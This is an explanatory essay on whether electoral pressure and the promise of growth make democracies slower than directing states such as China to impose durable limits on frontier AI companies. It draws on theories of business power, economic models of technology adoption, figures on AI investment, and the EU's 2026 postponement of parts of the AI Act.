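# Do elections and the promise of growth make democracies slower to limit AI companies than states that can give firms orders?

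## What is the claim, and what does it compare?

Governments try to control how companies build and sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems through laws, orders and agreements. Much of the debate is about which governments can restrain the few companies that make frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One common view is that democracies hesitate to impose limits, or drop them once they begin to have drawbacks, because elected politicians need a growing economy and AI companies promise growth and help pay for election campaigns. China is the usual contrast. It is a directing state, meaning that its rulers can order or coerce firms without facing competitive elections or independent courts, and on this view they are free to impose limits.

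The argument dates to at least 2023, when a commentary in the Taipei Times said the United States relied on voluntary guidance and self-regulation because it was reluctant to interfere with a technology that mattered so much to its competition with China. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells frontier models and campaigns for regulating them, put it more sharply in January 2026, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that so much money is at stake that even the simplest measures are politically difficult. But Amodei also expected authoritarian states to "simply keep going" if companies in democracies stopped. This differs from the common picture of China because it suggests that a government free to limit its companies may not want to.

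### The argument in five steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. Voters reward governments that deliver economic growth.
2. Officeholders see AI companies as a source of growth.
3. Officeholders therefore avoid binding limits on those companies.
4. Directing states do not face this pressure.
5. Limits on AI companies are therefore less durable in democracies than in directing states.

Election results can test whether voters reward growth. If they do, governing parties should gain votes when incomes rise and lose them when incomes fall. Even a firm link would not prove the argument, which needs voters to reward growth that comes from AI, and the gains may not reach most of them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that spending on data centres had sped up the American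 economy and lifted the stock market, which mostly benefited people with higher incomes. The data centres had also drawn local opposition in both parties. The argument fails at its first step if candidates lose votes by siding with the industry.

It is easier to establish what officeholders believe about AI and growth, since they talk about it constantly. Rugaber and colleagues reported that President Trump praised technology executives for a product that would bring "unbelievable growth". In Britain, Prime Minister Keir Starmer called AI "the way to secure growth", as quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. The claim's weak point is its unstated premise that limits would reduce growth. The same study points out that regulation does not always hinder growth and can increase trust in a technology. A minister who accepted that could want growth badly and still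 vote for limits. Speeches praising AI are therefore weak evidence for the claim. Better evidence would be a record of officeholders expecting a particular limit to harm the economy.

The argument is most open to challenge where it claims that this belief causes inaction. The best evidence for that claim would be a government weakening a measure straight after someone objected on economic grounds. In a case that looks like this, the White House postponed signing an executive order on AI in May 2026 over worries about American competitiveness, and the version that Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's time to review new models from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note by the law firm Taft. The sequence fits the argument but does not show that anyone was thinking about votes.

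Other explanations for inaction don't involve voters. Amodei recalled in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too indefinite for anyone to write good rules against them, which is why Anthropic at first backed only disclosure laws. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, blames dependence on company expertise and cites the testing agreements that a US government institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Cases where elected officials passed limits anyway count directly against the argument, and California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI.

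The contrast between democracies and states that can give firms orders is partly true by definition, because rulers of those states have no competitive election to lose. Only the part about growth can be tested with evidence. The argument would be stronger if those rulers kept costly limits on AI companies through a slump, and weaker if they loosened their rules when the economy slowed.

Testing the conclusion requires comparing similar limits, of similar severity, over similar periods. How quickly a country adopts a limit is a separate question from how long the limit lasts. A legislature may argue for three years over a law that then lasts for thirty, and a government can revoke an order as quickly as it drafted it. Counting repeals would make a country that never adopts a limit look stable, because it has nothing to repeal. A count of known retreats will also make democracies look worse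 than they are, because weakening a statute in a democracy usually takes a public vote, whereas an agency in a directing state can quietly stop enforcing a rule.

### Wanting votes and wanting growth

The argument treats the wish to be re-elected and the wish for growth as one motive. They come apart in both directions.

Rulers who don't face elections can still badly want growth. *Algorithmic A-Legality*, a 2025 paper on AI and the limits of law, draws on a distinction between input legitimacy, which a government earns by winning elections, and output legitimacy, which it earns by delivering results. It argues that when rulers rely on economic growth for their standing, failing to deliver it endangers the regime. An elected government that loses office after a recession can return to power later, but unelected rulers may not get a second chance. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024)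 describes China's approach as one that looks centralised but in practice stresses economic development and competition between regions. Growth can also motivate an elected politician who can't run again. The US constitution bars Trump from a third term, yet in September 2026 he was still promising never to stifle AI. The Republican Party did, however, face midterm elections five weeks later.

The wish for re-election can push politicians towards limits, depending on what voters want. A poll for the newsletter Transformer found that American voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If that preference is strong enough to change votes, elections make limits more likely, which is the opposite of what the argument claims. The poll alone doesn't show that it is, because people can favour a slowdown but vote on other issues,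 such as the price of petrol.

Rivalry with China is a further motive, and writers often combine it with the other two. The forum post *Regulate or Compete?* traces the fear of falling behind China through earlier American debates over privacy rules and the break-up of large technology companies. It argues that people overestimate the advantage China gets from autocracy, and that the United States could accept somewhat less innovation in exchange for guardrails. A general or an unelected party secretary would feel pressure from a rival just as an elected president does, so when a government cites China as its reason for dropping a limit, that is poor evidence about elections.

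### Types of government and types of instrument

The comparison also runs together who governs and what tools they use. Four terms help to separate them.

A *binding limit* is a rule on AI companies backed by a legal penalty or by a power to stop an activity. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has been in force since 1 January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). A rule can be binding without forbidding much. SB 53 makes developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but it gives no official the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Amodei now wants Congress to create that power, on the model of the agency that certifies aircraft.

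A *voluntary commitment* is a company's promise that no court or agency can enforce as such. One example is the White House accord of September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding".

*Direct state control* means steering firms by order, ownership, licence, contract or threat, instead of by rules that apply equally to all firms. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request. Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported. The OpenAI case is near the edge of the definition because a company is formally free to refuse a request.

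A *credible commitment* is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would be difficult or would harm whoever made it. The textbook example is a government that hands interest rates to an independent central bank, which makes its promise of low inflation more believable because ministers can no longer cut rates before an election. Statutes are harder to undo than executive orders. Repealing SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature, while a president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Under one clause of the June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the testing scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Under another clause, no one has a right to enforce the order in court. A developer who relied on the first clause therefore could not have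 sued to enforce it when, little more than three weeks later, releases began to wait on the administration.

Democracies and directing states both use general rules and direct control. Each cell of the table holds a real case.

| | General rules | Direct state control |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy** | California's SB 53 applies to all large frontier developers, with penalties that Mills puts at up to $1 million. | OpenAI limited a model's release in June 2026 at the administration's request, as AsiaOne reported. |
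| **Directing state** | China requires labels on AI-generated content, and in 2026 its internet regulator sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for violations, according to Mills. | In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. |

People who make the common argument tend to compare the top left of this table with the bottom right, a slow American statute with a sudden Chinese order. That comparison changes both the political system and the instrument. If the order turns out to be faster or shorter-lived, that may be because it is an order. Learning about elections requires comparing cells in the same column, such as Californian rules with Chinese rules, or American pressure on OpenAI with Chinese pressure on Ant. Comparing cells in the same row isolates the effect of the instrument.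 Both comparisons are better than the diagonal one, though neither is clean, since the United States and China differ in many ways besides how they choose their rulers.

The cells can also be hard to tell apart from outside. Two anonymous sources told the broadcaster CNBC that the Trump administration began deciding in July 2026 which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. American testing is voluntary by the official's account, but by the sources' account it is a form of control that no statute describes.

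### Three meanings of durability

A limit can last in the sense that it remains law, that officials keep enforcing it, or that it is not weakened. It can last in one of these senses without lasting in the others.

A rule stays on the books if nobody repeals it, strikes it down or overrides it. Colorado enacted AI rules and then cut them back (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). The federal Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would have temporarily suspended certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Only the first of these was Colorado's own decision, so a count of weakened state laws would mix the effect of a state's voters with that of federal power.

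Enforcement depends on what officials do after a law passes. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that the state's choices about this will affect AI governance well beyond its borders. Officials can also enforce a practice that has no public text. The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and asking which models it covered. Such a system may restrain companies more than SB 53 does, but it would leave almost no record if the administration abandoned it.

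Strength is the hardest of the three to measure. Legislators can weaken a law without repealing it, as the EU did in July 2026 when it postponed the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems. A law can also weaken without any change to its text, because the technology advances. Amodei judged in June 2026 that early government action was already at least a year behind. Hashim and colleagues otherwise admired the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, but similarly complained that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then, a rule that fits today's models may constrain very little, and a study that looked only for repeals and amendments would still record it as fully durable.

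### Where the companies and the rules are

As of December 2026, most frontier AI comes from American companies, and their main competitors are Chinese. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the American signatories of the White House accord as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The European Union mainly regulates models built elsewhere, so it has fewer companies of its own to protect. The United States has no national AI law. It has the voluntary testing scheme, the White House accord and state disclosure laws such as SB 53. Congress also has three bills before it that Hashim and colleagues say would each let the government block dangerous models. The EU has had a comprehensive AI Act since 2024, which bans some uses and sorts others by risk. Its transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and the postponed high-risk duties will follow in December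 2027 and August 2028, according to Mills. China has no single AI statute and relies on several regulations under its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Chee summarises these regulations as covering the legality of data, the labelling of content and the protection of minors. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration also published a safety framework that Mills says extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models.

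## Why might elected governments avoid limiting AI companies?

Ministers may drop a rule because they expect it to make firms invest less, even if no firm has lobbied against it. Political scientists call this *structural power*, the influence firms have because governments depend on their investment. *Instrumental power* is the influence firms gain through lobbying, donations and campaign spending. A ban on corporate donations would weaken instrumental power but not structural power.

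### Falling investment as a punishment

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Market as Prison" (1982) that many reforms are punished by unemployment or a sluggish economy. This happens because firms must be induced to invest, hire or cut their prices, and nobody can compel them to, as Farrelly explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007). Farrelly gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight, which some voters would like but no party does, because jobs and capital would disappear. According to Social Science Works, Lindblom once expected a counterforce to form whenever one interest grew too strong, but later gave up that view because corporations have far more money, knowledge and organisation than other groups.

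In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, a 1977 essay that Jacobin reprinted in 2020, the sociologist Fred Block argued that governments need a healthy economy because it supplies the taxes and borrowing power that pay for the state, and because a serious slump destroys public support. Since private investment largely determines how the economy does, he argued, investors have a veto over policy, though he did not think they use it deliberately. Each firm judges for itself whether a country is stable, whether taxes will rise and whether officials interfere, and Block called the sum of these judgements business confidence.

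Block illustrated this veto by describing a typical left-wing government, based on several real ones, including Salvador Allende's in Chile. After the election, speculators sell the currency because they expect inflation. The government can calm them by giving up its programme. If it presses on, money leaves the country and ministers respond with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. The controls frighten domestic firms too, so investment falls, unemployment rises, and the government loses office in an election or a coup. None of this requires businesses to conspire, and Block regarded lobbying and donations as "the icing on the cake". Business confidence can also fall in response to reforms that would help business in the long run, which might include a rule that prevented a major AI accident.

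It is less clear that AI companies have this kind of power. Block's veto belongs to investors as a whole, and a single industry can usually cut its spending without causing a slump. The United States in 2026 is a partial exception, because spending on data centres had sped up the whole economy. The threat to investment also depends on the limit. Reporting serious incidents, as California's SB 53 requires, costs a developer little compared with a data centre. But if officials can keep a finished model off the market, the developer could lose the revenue it needs to pay for the data centre. Structural power should therefore make governments readier to demand disclosure than to let officials stop a release, and California did choose disclosure. However, that choice also fits Amodei's explanation that nobody yet knew enough to write stricter rules.

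The dependence is probably strongest for small jurisdictions, since a firm can build in a neighboring one instead. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, applies Lindblom's ideas to the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory. But companies also need governments. A reviewer of Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* in The New York Review of Books took from it the rule that no market exists without the protection of political authority. An AI company that threatens to leave has to find another place with dependable courts, enough electricity and permission to build.

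### When the dependence on capital holds

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to test the claim that every government under capitalism must protect the owners of wealth. They found it false for policies already in force, since the right taxes and transfers can make almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners compatible with continued private investment. But the claim can hold before a policy starts, because investors who expect redistribution may invest less, even if the policy would not reduce investment once in place.

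A tax on profits can leave the return on new investment unchanged once it is in force, yet discourage investment if it is announced in advance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government taxes profits at 50% but lets firms deduct whatever they invest. A firm that invests $100 saves $50 in tax, so the investment costs it $50. If the investment brings in $110 a year later, the firm keeps $55 after tax. That is a 10% return, the same as it would earn with no tax. Now suppose the government announces the same tax this year but starts it next year. A firm that invests $100 this year gets no deduction and still keeps only $55 of the $110. It would do better to pay the $100 out to its owners before the tax begins.

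The example works only if the government can design such a tax and firms trust it not to change the rate. If firms expect another increase every year, a problem economists call time inconsistency, the harmful waiting period never ends.

Both findings concern redistribution, and only one applies easily to AI. The reassuring finding doesn't show that a strict limit would be harmless to investment, because a well-designed tax can leave the rate of return on an investment unchanged, whereas a ban on releasing a model can eliminate it. The finding about anticipation applies more directly, because companies may hold back while legislators argue over an undefined limit. They may also rush to release models before the limit takes effect. Either way, a long gap between announcement and enforcement, such as the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act, has a drawback.

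Block identified other conditions in which the investors' veto fails. In a major war, governments control the movement of capital and military orders keep factories busy. In a depression, investment has already collapsed, so the threat of withdrawing it loses its force. Franklin Roosevelt took the United States off the gold standard in 1933, a step that would normally have sent capital abroad, but investors could see no safer country to send it to. When business recovers, it regains its veto, and officials then have to undo some of what they did in the crisis. Block expected them to keep the reforms that had proved most useful to business, which implies that limits are more likely to last if companies come to rely on them.

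The theory is less helpful for predicting what a particular government will do. In an epilogue written in 2020, Block thought the pandemic slump might give a Democratic government an opening like Roosevelt's to pass a Green New Deal. The Democrats won the presidency and Congress but never passed one. Block had said that reform would also require powerful pressure from social movements, so the outcome doesn't refute the theory, but it does mean that a weakened veto isn't enough to produce a reform.

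However, business often loses political battles, even in ordinary times. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, noted that earlier theories of the state's dependence on capital could not easily explain these defeats. This may be partly because capitalism does not favour every firm in the same way, and Culpepper expected researchers to stop assuming that it does. A limit on the most capable models would hurt the companies that make them but could help a competitor with weaker ones. A bank or hospital that buys AI might welcome a rule that made AI systems more reliable.

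### From growth to votes

Elections matter in the structural argument because governments need public support. The common argument begins with the claim that voters reward growth, which political scientists call *economic voting*. Someone with no opinion about AI can still vote against a government because unemployment went up, and a minister who knows this may be reluctant to upset a growing industry.

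Economic voting protects AI companies less if voters judge a government by their own finances rather than by the national economy, because a boom may not improve their finances. If AI raised output but put many people out of work, economic voting could push a government to limit AI companies.

Election timing gives politicians a reason to avoid limiting AI companies. A data centre brings construction jobs before the next election, while the harm that a limit would prevent may not come until after it. Voters are also unlikely to credit politicians for preventing an accident, since they never see it happen.

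### Small groups and quiet issues

Instrumental power depends on who can organise. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* why a few firms can have more influence than a large public. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule would cost six AI companies $100 million each and be worth slightly less than $7 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $2 billion in total and the companies would lose $600 million. Yet few people have a reason to campaign for the rule, because they would benefit whether or not they wrote to their representative, while each company has good reason to hire lobbyists. Higher stakes don't solve this by themselves, because one more letter makes almost no difference even if the person writing it thinks AI could kill them.

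In *Regulating AI*, an essay for a conference on the economics of AI, Callander (2025) of Stanford's business school draws on Olson to argue that the weight of the interest groups on each side is a better guide to a political outcome than opinion polls. A group's weight depends on how many votes it can deliver, which depends on how many people work in the industry and its supply chain, public sympathy for its message, its money and where its votes are located. AI companies are rich but employ few people for their size, and they have made enemies in some of the places where they build. But money can make up for much of this weakness. Callander warns of the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which used the enormous market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

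Other research puts less emphasis on money. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the politics of corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The managers of large companies generally got the rules they wanted, which Culpepper attributed to their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators rather than to campaign donations. Few voters or journalists care about takeover rules. Culpepper explains that few politicians spend months mastering the subject and then fight the managers over it, because doing so would win them hardly any votes.

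Business can win without any new law. A blog review of the book *Quiet politics* (2011) describes a Dutch committee on takeovers that was dominated by managers. They achieved their main aim, which was to keep their defences against hostile bids, although the committee might look like a failure. An AI company that prefers the present rules could likewise be content with a commission that never reaches agreement.

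Culpepper found that business power depends on *salience*, meaning how much voters notice an issue and let it affect their vote. *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, the introduction to a 2021 journal issue about Culpepper's book, quotes the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". The book's contrasting case is executive pay, which does anger the public. The finding may hold less firmly for AI companies, because most of the evidence comes from company law, and takeover rules don't bring countries the kind of growth that governments expect from AI. According to the introduction, the articles in that issue also found that salience is socially constructed, so campaigners and companies can both try to change it, campaigners by publicising an accident, for example, and companies by talking about China.

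### A race between learning and power

Callander thinks the answer is easy for a familiar technology: impose good rules before the industry is strong enough to resist them. But nobody yet knows what good rules for AI are. Officials can wait and learn, but by the time they know what to do, the industry may be able to stop them. Callander therefore describes regulation as a race between policymakers and a new interest group.

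It is hard for officials to learn about AI's harms before the industry becomes strong enough to resist limits. Callander assumes that most harms to society become visible only when people use a technology, so officials learn faster as the industry grows. Growth also brings the industry money, employees and allies. The companies may know more about the harms than officials do, but they have little reason to share this knowledge because they hope to profit from AI. Callander cites work with Li, which found that competition between firms makes this information harder to get.

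Political power can also affect which technology an industry adopts. The first companies in a market are usually the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. A newcomer with a different and perhaps safer design then has reason to copy them, so that nobody can use the standards against it. Callander thinks the industry may settle on whichever approach it happened to try first.

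Callander suggests ways to stop market power from turning into political power. Besides an independent agency, these include keeping the richest parts of the industry in separate companies from the parts that have many jobs and a popular message. Rivals might then lobby against one another and reveal what they know. Anthropic's campaign for regulation is already a small example of such a split.

The essay makes an argument without a formal model or data. Its weakest assumption is that the industry's ability to block limits keeps rising as the industry grows. Growth also makes an industry more visible, and if Culpepper is right, visibility reduces business power. The cryptocurrency example shows how quickly a young industry can turn market value into donations, but it doesn't show whether officials had learned what limits the industry needed.

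### Should a government wait?

Economists disagree about whether slowing AI down would help a government learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine a planner who wants the best for society and has no election to fight. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each quiet year makes the planner more confident that no disaster is coming. If μ is the planner's estimate of the chance of a disaster, and λ the rate at which a disaster would arrive if there is to be one, then

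dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

The planner moves a sector to the new technology when the extra output today is worth more than the expected loss. The expected loss is the current risk of a disaster (μλ), times the chance that the sector could not switch back, times the value of what society would then lose.

In their numerical example, the planner initially estimates a 20% chance of disaster. The disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors could not switch back. By the formula above, the estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Adoption should take about 40 years to complete if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

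In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, although politicians usually conclude the opposite. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when the future gains are very large, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. This result holds only if the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed damage of one to five times the sector's output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology faster. In either case, private firms adopt it too early if they bear only part of the damage.

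Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the way this planner learns. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge comes with time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans calls that lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing. The alternative model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out in the first period equals the share of AI adopted in it. Full adoption is therefore a complete test. When the planner can withdraw AI afterwards, full adoption is worth

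b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where b is the benefit in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight given to the second period. Take a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and a weight of 0.9. A planner who couldn't learn anything would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 33%. One who could learn and then withdraw it would accept a chance of up to about 49%.

If adoption is irreversible, a planner who was inclined to adopt AI should go more slowly, while one who was inclined to refuse may still want to try a little to learn from it. In Gans's model, learning in the lab never gives a reason to speed up.

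Which account fits depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model can break into a computer network, and the American government's testing of new models relies on learning about harms in this way. The effects of AI on schools or employment are much harder to test in advance. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, mentions misinformation, education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. The difficulty of assessing those harms is a poor reason to rush out a model whose main danger testers could find beforehand.

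Callander agrees with Gans about learning. But while Gans treats adoption as either reversible or irreversible, Callander argues that it becomes less reversible every year because the industry gains the power to resist limits. A government that follows Gans's advice and adopts AI quickly to learn about it may no longer be able to act on what it has learned.

### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers make the race easier to follow. Suppose the chance that officials understand the harm by year t is 1 − 0.8^t, so that each year they have a one-in-five chance of working it out if they haven't already. Suppose the chance that the industry can block a limit is 0.1t, rising by ten percentage points a year. If the two are independent, the chance of an effective limit in year t is

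(1 − 0.8^t) × (1 − 0.1t).

The last column of the table shows what happens if the industry's blocking power grows half as fast.

| Year | Officials understand the harm | Industry can block a limit | Chance of an effective limit | Chance if blocking grows half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 29% | 32% |
| 4 | 59% | 40% | 35% | 47% |
| 6 | 74% | 60% | 30% | 52% |
| 8 | 83% | 80% | 17% | 50% |
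| 10 | 89% | 100% | 0% | 45% |

The best time to act is year 4, when the chance of success is about 35% and officials still have a 41% chance of not understanding the harm. A government that waits until it is nearly certain has no chance of success. If blocking power grows half as fast, the best time is year 6 and the chance of success is about 52%.

Slowing the industry would not necessarily produce that improvement. If learning and power both come from growth, as Callander assumes, halving the speed of growth delays both equally, so the peak moves to year 8 but stays at 35%. Slower growth raises the peak only if officials keep learning at the old speed, as lab learning would allow. Doubling the speed of learning without slowing the industry also gives a peak of 52%, in year 3. This supports early disclosure and testing rules, even for people who think it is too soon for anything stricter.

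### Which parts depend on elections?

Only some of these mechanisms need voters, and public attention to AI would affect each of them differently.

| Mechanism | Does it need elections? | What would high salience change? |
|---|---|---|
| Falling investment | No. Any state that relies on private investment for revenue is exposed to it. | Very little, since investors respond to expected profits. |
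| Economic voting | Yes. | Voters might judge a government on AI's harms as well as on growth. |
| Small groups against a large public | No, though donations and campaign spending do. | Politicians could win votes by opposing the industry. |
| The race between learning and power | In part. Officials need time to learn under any system. | The industry might find it harder to block limits as it grew. |

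Elections therefore explain less than the common argument suggests. Block's first reason why governments depend on investors, the need for revenue, also applies to an unelected ruler whose economy relies on private firms. The second, the need for public support, can apply without elections too, since Block wrote of governments losing power "one way or another". Companies can also lobby officials who never face voters. Elections add regular dates on which a government can lose power because of a slump, and campaigns that an industry can help pay for.

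Elections also provide the main check on the industry's power. Culpepper's finding that public attention restrains business depends on politicians who fear losing votes over an issue, so it gives no reason to expect the same effect where voters can't remove anyone from office. In the illustrative calculation, if public attention stopped the industry's blocking power from rising after year 4, the chance of an effective limit would keep growing, to about 54% in year 10, instead of falling to zero.

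High salience would not always lead to limits, however. It gives more weight to what voters want, and they may want cheap AI services or a lead over China. A recession could also make the economy the most salient issue, which would give investors more influence just as AI became more familiar.

Voters may notice whether a legislature regulates AI but not how an agency later defines a frontier model or decides which tests count. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, concluded from newer research that quiet politics seems "alive and well" even in a noisier period. An industry that loses the public vote on a limit can still try to weaken it when officials write the technical rules.

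## Has the promise of growth weakened AI rules in democracies?

### How much growth is at stake

At least in the United States, a government that wants growth has reason to look after the AI industry. American businesses increased their investment in computers and related equipment at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and the economy as a whole grew at 3.4%, its fastest pace in a year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that spending on data centres, software and information equipment made up about half of American growth in the year to the second quarter. That figure does not subtract imports, and much of the equipment comes from abroad.

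Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so spending on imports does not raise it. If an American company spends $100 on chips from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 for investment and subtract $100 for imports. If the company also pays $40 to local builders, GDP rises by $40. A spending boom can therefore be much larger than the increase in output it causes.

Economists who correct for imports still disagree about how much AI spending adds to growth. Soto, Thieu and Allen of the Federal Reserve Board estimated that it added 0.73 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the 2.1% total, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). For the third quarter, the economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software was almost cancelled out by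 imports of computers and chips. But his calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, where more of the money stays in the country. Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* (2026) quoted Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, as saying that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimated that it added 1.3 points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The Federal Reserve estimate is probably the best guide because it covers buildings and power supply and also allows for imports.

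None of these figures measures how much growth a country would lose by limiting AI, because some of the money and labour would go elsewhere. Rainey reported that data centres were crowding out home building, which fell at a rate of 3.3%. But estimates of investment also miss the growth that comes from AI making shareholders richer. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites research by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025 to rising wealth, though AI shares were only one source of that wealth.

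Most other democracies have no building boom on this scale. Their ministers hope instead that workers will produce more by using AI, but voters can't yet reward a government for gains that are still forecasts. In Britain, a committee of MPs quoted OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026)).

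### What the European Union postponed

The EU's AI Act is the best test of whether the promise of growth weakens AI rules, because legislators passed a binding law and then reopened it. The EU published the act in its official journal in July 2024. Two months later Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report on competitiveness to the European Commission, the EU's executive, that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. He counted the AI Act among the rules burdening Europe's technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission refused. Draghi called for a pause on part of the act in September, and in November the Commission proposed one in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes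 the package's aim as cutting the administrative burden on businesses and so "making the EU more competitive".

Legislators had to hurry because many of the duties they wanted to postpone were due to start on 2 August 2026. A dispute about AI in products delayed an agreement that observers had expected in April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to start.

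The regulation mainly postpones the rules for *high-risk* systems, those that could seriously affect someone's safety or rights. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for systems built into products such as medical devices and toys now apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

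Some other changes have no end date. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission can write similar requirements into the separate machinery law. For several other kinds of product, the Commission can limit the act where existing product law already has similar requirements for AI, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* gives the official reason for moving machinery, which was that the two laws might overlap. Whether the move weakens protection depends on the requirements the Commission writes.

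Legislators kept the act's eight existing bans, which cover practices such as social scoring and have applied since February 2025. From 2 December 2026, they also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse. The European Commission's guide *AI Act* counts this as a ninth ban. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts it as two, and concludes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

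The EU weakened its AI law but left the rules for companies that build frontier models, the ones the common argument is about, largely unchanged. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the law since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them on schedule a year later. The delay mostly helps businesses that sell or use AI for hiring, lending and similar decisions.

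### Growth or unfinished standards?

The Commission changed its position within months of business leaders and Draghi complaining about competitiveness, which fits the claim that the promise of growth weakened the law. But a technical problem was also getting worse during those months.

A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026). The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Without the other standards, a maker of hiring software would have had to guess what the law required, so even a government with no interest in growth might have postponed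 the rules.

Late standards also explain which rules the EU delayed. The rules for general-purpose models went ahead, and the Commission hasn't asked for standards for those because companies can use a code of practice. But late standards don't explain the permanent changes to product rules well. The Commission could have waited for standards without taking machinery out of the act's direct reach.

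Another explanation is American pressure. The AI Now Institute describes how the Trump administration used meetings in Davos, Paris and Munich in early 2025 to attack foreign regulation as a hostile act against American companies. The Commission withdrew a planned law on AI liability in February 2025. But the rules for general-purpose models survived, even though American pressure should have been strongest there, since most of the leading models are American. The institute also noted that the EU had reasons to resist, because visibly giving way would be embarrassing and its digital rules were a rare source of leverage in trade disputes with Washington.

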